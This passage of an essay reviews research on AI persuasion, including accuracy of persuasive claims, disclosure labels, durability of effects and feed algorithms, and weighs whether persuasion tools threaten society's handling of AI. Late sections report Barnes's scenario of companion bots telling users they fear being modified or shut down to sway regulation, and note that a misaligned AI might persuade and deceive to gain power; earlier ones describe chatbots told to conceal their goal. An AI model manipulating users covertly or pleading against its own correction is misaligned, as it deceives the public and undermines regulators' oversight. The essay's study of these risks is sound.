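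The AI was also about as effective when it used half as many words and a third fewer claims. This is a little surprising given how well claim density predicts persuasion about policy. The experiment could reliably detect only large differences, so the extra words and claims may still have helped. But answering a believer's particular reasons may matter more than adding facts.

These results suggest that evidence can still change ideological beliefs. In the second experiment, 23% of the people who had leaned towards believing their theory leaned towards disbelieving it after the conversation. Among those who said that most or all of the people close to them shared the theory, the conversation lowered belief by about 7 points relative to a chat on an unrelated subject.

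However, these people had agreed to take part in an online study, and they listened to the other side for several minutes without anyone from their own side replying. Kokotajlo worries about a movement that keeps using persuasion tools on its own members. Such a movement could prepare them for the counterarguments, or teach them to distrust any chatbot but its own. To test that, researchers would need to measure how people respond to good evidence after using such a tool for months.

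### Persuasive claims and accurate ones

If AI persuades people mainly with facts, the accuracy of those facts matters. For the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims using an AI with web search, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. They rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the most persuasive settings produced less accurate claims. When they told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would make almost 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

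False claims don't seem to be more persuasive in themselves. The team told one large open model to use made-up information, and this didn't make it more persuasive. That test was rather weak, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from the full set of conversations, where the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy therefore looks more like a by-product of making a lot of claims, probably because a model told to keep producing evidence runs out of good evidence and keeps making claims anyway.

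Listeners mostly fail to notice inaccurate claims. In the comparison with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers had almost no relationship with the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

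This suggests a narrower version of premise 2, in which AI persuasion by text favours whoever can supply plenty of relevant claims, and listeners do little to filter out the false ones. This gives no special advantage to falsehood, and truth has an advantage when the persuader has to be accurate, because there is less good evidence for a false position. Whether the persuader has to be accurate depends on the people who build and run the system.

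### What the defences would be

Kokotajlo writes several times in his post that defences will improve, and a commenter asked him which defences he had in mind. The commenter could think of only two that would work in the long run. People could solve "meta-philosophy", that is, understand good reasoning well enough to build AIs that filter out arguments that are persuasive but not correct. Otherwise, they could retreat into a bubble of trusted people and AIs and block everything from outside. Kokotajlo mostly agreed about the long run. For the nearer future, he mentioned Wikipedia and the internet's searchable record of what people have said. He also mentioned debate, a proposed method in which AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, but he wasn't confident that it would work.

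Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this kind of disclosure on 1,500 UK adults during the week before the rule took effect. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign and had instructions to use facts and conceal its goal. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw that notice along with the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its goal.

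The chatbot moved people who saw no label by 12.6 points and those who saw the plain label by 13.1, so the label made no meaningful difference. About 98% of those without a label already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added almost no information. Showing people the instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. Those who saw them argued back more and were more willing to support penalties for the campaign.

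In *Just the Facts*, a warning weakened persuasion much less. Costello and colleagues told 132 believers beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and belief still fell by 9.1 points, which they couldn't distinguish from the usual 10.9. The study might have missed a modest reduction in the effect, but its estimates make a halving unlikely. Being told that an AI will try to persuade you is a milder warning, though, than reading that a campaign told it to hide this.

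Disclosure could also become a weaker defence as people get used to it, and it depends on campaigns reporting their instructions honestly, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. It doesn't specifically target falsehood either, so a health agency that disclosed its chatbot's instructions might lose as much influence as a campaign promoting a bad policy. By contrast, the accuracy instruction in the conspiracy experiments weakened the false case and left the true one almost unchanged.

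Developers can also train models to refuse requests for harmful persuasion. The AI safety group FAR.AI (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for things like radicalisation, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Refusals protect the public only if all capable models refuse, including open ones that anyone can retrain. They are also hard to extend to ordinary politics, because a company would then be deciding which causes its models argue for, giving it the kind of power over public debate that worried Hackenburg and colleagues.

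The conspiracy studies also suggest a more active defence, using AI to correct false beliefs on a large scale. The result for the single tailored message is encouraging because a short message is much easier to deliver than a long conversation. But people would have to read it, and most believers aren't looking for a correction. Companies that compete for users may have little reason to offer corrections unprompted, since participants preferred the AI that argued for the conspiracy. A campaign that runs its own model can also leave out the instruction to be accurate.

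## Whether persuasion in experiments adds up to a less capable society

The chatbot experiments measure how one conversation changes one person's mind. Kokotajlo's third premise is about a society's ability to work out what is true and act on it, and his fourth is about how that society handles AI. Persuasion can affect a society only if it reaches many people and either lasts or keeps happening. Even then, it might change people's opinions without making them worse at reasoning.

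### How long persuasion lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in their comparison of AI with expert humans. After a typical gap of ten months, 2,782 people rated the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

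In the earlier *Science* study, which had a shorter follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Together, the results suggest that most of the effect disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer, though this inference is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

The part of the shift that lasted is evidence that the persuasion was real, because people who had rushed through the survey, or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, would probably not still show a difference months later. But about 85% of the shift had gone, so a single conversation looks like a weak way to change a society's beliefs.

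### From opinions to actions

A persuader who wants a donation or a vote needs the effect to last only until the person acts. In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a chat on an unrelated subject, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

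Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested political behaviour on 14,779 UK adults in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. Each participant discussed one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

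Conversations that changed opinions more didn't reliably produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. With so few conditions, the researchers could have missed a moderate relationship. But the instruction to argue from facts and evidence, which was among the best at changing opinions, produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

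Results about opinions may therefore be a poor guide to what chatbots can get people to do. The petition results also suggest that persuasion tools could affect politics without changing average opinion, because a movement could use them to get its existing supporters to act. That use is close to Kokotajlo's realistic scenario, in which people use the tools on themselves.

### How many people a persuader reaches

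Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that researchers focus too much on how well a message works and too little on how many people see it. High-exposure content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but highly persuasive content is rarely tens of times as persuasive. In the expert study, for example, the AI was about 1.8 times as persuasive as the humans, so a human campaign could match its immediate effect by reaching about 1.8 times as many people.

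The shift in average opinion can be estimated by multiplying the share of adults who talk to the AI by the average effect of a conversation. This assumes that the effects from the expert study hold outside it, that people who have no conversation don't change their minds, and that nobody passes on what they heard. If 10% of adults talk to the AI once, average opinion moves by 10% of 12.9 points, or 1.29 points, at first and by 0.19 points months later. The other cases below also assume that arguing against a policy works as well as arguing for it.

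| Who has one conversation | Change in average opinion at first (points) | Change months later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of adults, with an AI in favour | +1.29 | +0.19 |
| 50% of adults, with an AI in favour | +6.45 | +0.95 |
| 10% with an AI in favour, another 10% with an equally good AI against | 0 | 0 |
| 10% with an AI in favour, another 20% with expert humans against | −0.17 | +0.11 |

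In the last case, the humans lead at first because they talk to twice as many people. The AI leads later, but by so little that the ranking could easily be wrong.

The effect of repeated conversations is harder to model. Suppose the same 10% of adults talk to the AI twelve times over a year. If each conversation only restores an effect that has faded, average opinion never moves by more than 1.29 points. If each conversation instead causes a lasting change of 1.9 points and these changes add up in full, the total is 22.8 points among those people and 2.28 points across the population. Assuming that they add up in full is generous, because people would approach the end of the opinion scale and the AI would run out of new arguments.

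Researchers and pundits have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media fade quickly after one exposure but accumulate over several, as Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Persuasion*. It is not yet known whether the effects of conversations with AI also accumulate, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this question for future research.

Kokotajlo thought that even single-digit effects would have a big impact on society. A lasting shift of 0.19 points is far smaller than he had in mind, but his reasoning depends partly on compounding, which the arithmetic leaves out. He wrote that a tool giving a movement's ideas a 10% higher replication rate would be a big deal. If that advantage held for ten rounds of sharing, the ideas would have about 2.6 times as many copies as without it (1.1 to the power of ten). The conversation experiments can't show whether this happens,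 because they didn't track what participants later told other people.

The arithmetic also covers opinions, not actions. In a country with 50 million adults, an AI as effective as those in the second petition experiment could collect nearly a million extra signatures by talking to 10% of them. But five million people would first have to talk to it for several minutes. The researchers paid their participants, and most campaigns would struggle to get the same attention from the public.

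In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect this difficulty to continue. They predict that most people will keep consuming little political news, and that AI will reinforce existing habits more than it transforms them. This forecast is reasonable for a campaign that has to find its own audience, but less reassuring about the companies behind the most popular chatbots, which already have one.

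The philosopher Robin McKenna, in the draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids?*, argues that how much AI persuasion there is and who controls it matter more than how skilled it is. Anyone with the resources to build a persuasive AI can fairly easily deploy it on a huge scale. A few powerful actors could then dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people use to discuss public questions. McKenna considers cases where the arguments are genuine, so the worry doesn't depend on lies or on AI being better than humans at persuasion. If reach matters this much, Kokotajlo had good reason to take feeds more seriously than chatbots.

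### What experiments on feeds found

Feed experiments avoid some of the problems with paid conversations, because participants use real platforms for weeks or months. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned US users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed in the summer of 2023. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

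Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved their opinions in a conservative direction. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The algorithm showed users more conservative content and fewer posts from traditional media.

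Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appear in a chronological feed. Algorithms may likewise have changed whom people followed before earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram began, which could help explain why those experiments found no political effect from switching to chronological feeds.

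This is the best evidence for Kokotajlo's claim about single-digit effects, and the persistence looks a bit like stickiness. But only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, a setting they had chosen and most users hadn't, so the algorithm might affect other people differently. The algorithm also had no significant effect on party identification or affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one.

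In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried to improve social media feeds by using a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. In total, 9,386 people took part for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some kept their normal feeds, and the others got one of five alternatives. One moved constructive posts up the feed, and another added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

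Taken together, the alternatives reduced the gap in warmth towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The gap had grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so this would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. The researchers detected no effect on news knowledge or support for partisan violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and they expect a larger effect if a platform made the same changes for everyone.

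The two experiments give premise 3 modest support. Feeds can change political opinions and hostility between parties during ordinary use, but the size and direction of the change depend on how the platform ranks posts. The alternative feeds had no detectable effect on news knowledge, the outcome closest to measuring whether people know what is going on.

### When opinion change makes a society worse at thinking

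A change in opinion doesn't show whether collective epistemics have improved or worsened. If an AI moves people five points towards a well-supported view of vaccines, the public has become better informed. Many policy opinions also depend on values, so changing them may not make anyone more right or wrong.

Opinion can also become more divided while the average stays the same. If two equally persuasive AIs take opposite sides of an issue and each talks only to its own side's supporters, the two groups could move up to 25.8 points further apart. The actual increase would probably be smaller, since people who already agree have less room to move. Even so, the groups could find it harder to compromise, and Kokotajlo thinks this kind of strife makes society less capable.

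A better measure would compare beliefs with the truth. In *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, Bos and Bosi (2026) model the state of collective knowledge mathematically as the average distance between people's beliefs and the truth. In their model, AI systems introduce errors, people pass them on, and developers train the next systems partly on what people have said. If checking removes errors faster than the network amplifies them, the errors die out. Otherwise they keep growing, even though nobody is trying to persuade anyone.

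Liu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*, model a different mechanism. A reliable AI summary attracts readers who don't closely match any one publication's interests. Publishers then have less reason to offer broadly useful information and cater more to the readers who remain, so balanced AI can make human-written content more polarized.

Both results are theoretical, but they make it harder to test Kokotajlo's argument by watching society. If public knowledge got worse as AI spread, persuasion tools would be only one possible cause. Measuring how far a society's beliefs are from the truth also misses how well it uses them. None of these experiments ran a direct test, which might give whole communities different persuasion tools for several months and compare how well they handled a shared problem.

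### From poor judgement to AI risk

For premise 4 to hold, worse judgement has to affect decisions about AI. To limit a dangerous system, governments have to notice the danger, believe the people warning about it, agree on a response and get rivals to cooperate. Persuasion tools could interfere with any of these steps. For example, a political party might dismiss a correct warning because its opponents gave it first, or two countries might fail to reach an agreement that both need. Delay brings the point of no return closer if AI keeps spreading and improving in the meantime, because the remaining options become less effective or harder to carry out.

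Barnes described a more direct route in *Risks from AI persuasion*. Companies facing unwelcome regulation could win public sympathy by having each companion bot tell its user that it is afraid regulators will modify it or shut it down. Kokotajlo suspected that bots might start doing this without instruction from the companies. He asked GPT-3 about such a regulation five times. Two answers supported the regulation, two opposed it and one was confused. Five answers from such an old model provide almost no evidence about current systems.

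Barnes also thought persuasion probably had its own point of no return. Once sufficiently persuasive systems are common, the people who control them could take over any effort to make AI truthful and use it for their own agenda. But if people adopt trustworthy assistants first, those assistants could protect them by filtering out manipulation.

The evidence for premise 4 is thin. Stray and colleagues cite research suggesting that affective polarization makes governance and compromise harder, but they acknowledge that other scholars find limited evidence linking it to political violence or support for undemocratic norms. None of the persuasion experiments measured a decision about AI policy. Their participants were also members of the public, while many important decisions about AI are made by a small number of officials and company executives. They might be harder to persuade than the average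 survey participant, or they might face much more determined attempts to persuade them.

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. People who want to slow AI development could use persuasion tools too, and if they succeeded, there would be more time to reduce the risk. Kokotajlo expects larger factions to have better tools, though the success of cheap open models makes that less certain.

Barnes guessed that the threat from persuasion was "maybe 10x smaller" than standard alignment failure, but she still thought it large enough to be worth working on if there were practical ways to reduce it. The figure depends on which cases count as persuasion and which as alignment failure, because a misaligned AI might also use persuasion to gain power. Counting differently, she suggested that about a quarter of scenarios resembling alignment failure would involve significant persuasion across society,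 and almost all would involve some deception.

Her estimate dates from 2021, before most of the experiments. The experiments make strong AI persuasion look more feasible than it did then, but she also had to guess how society would respond, and they provide much less evidence about that. She wanted stronger evidence than usual on this subject because she had the impression that most past worries about epistemic decline had been wrong. Her guess is compatible with Kokotajlo's 5% credence that persuasion tools matter more than alignment, because someone could think that persuasion is most likely a tenth as important and still see a 5% chance that it is the bigger problem.
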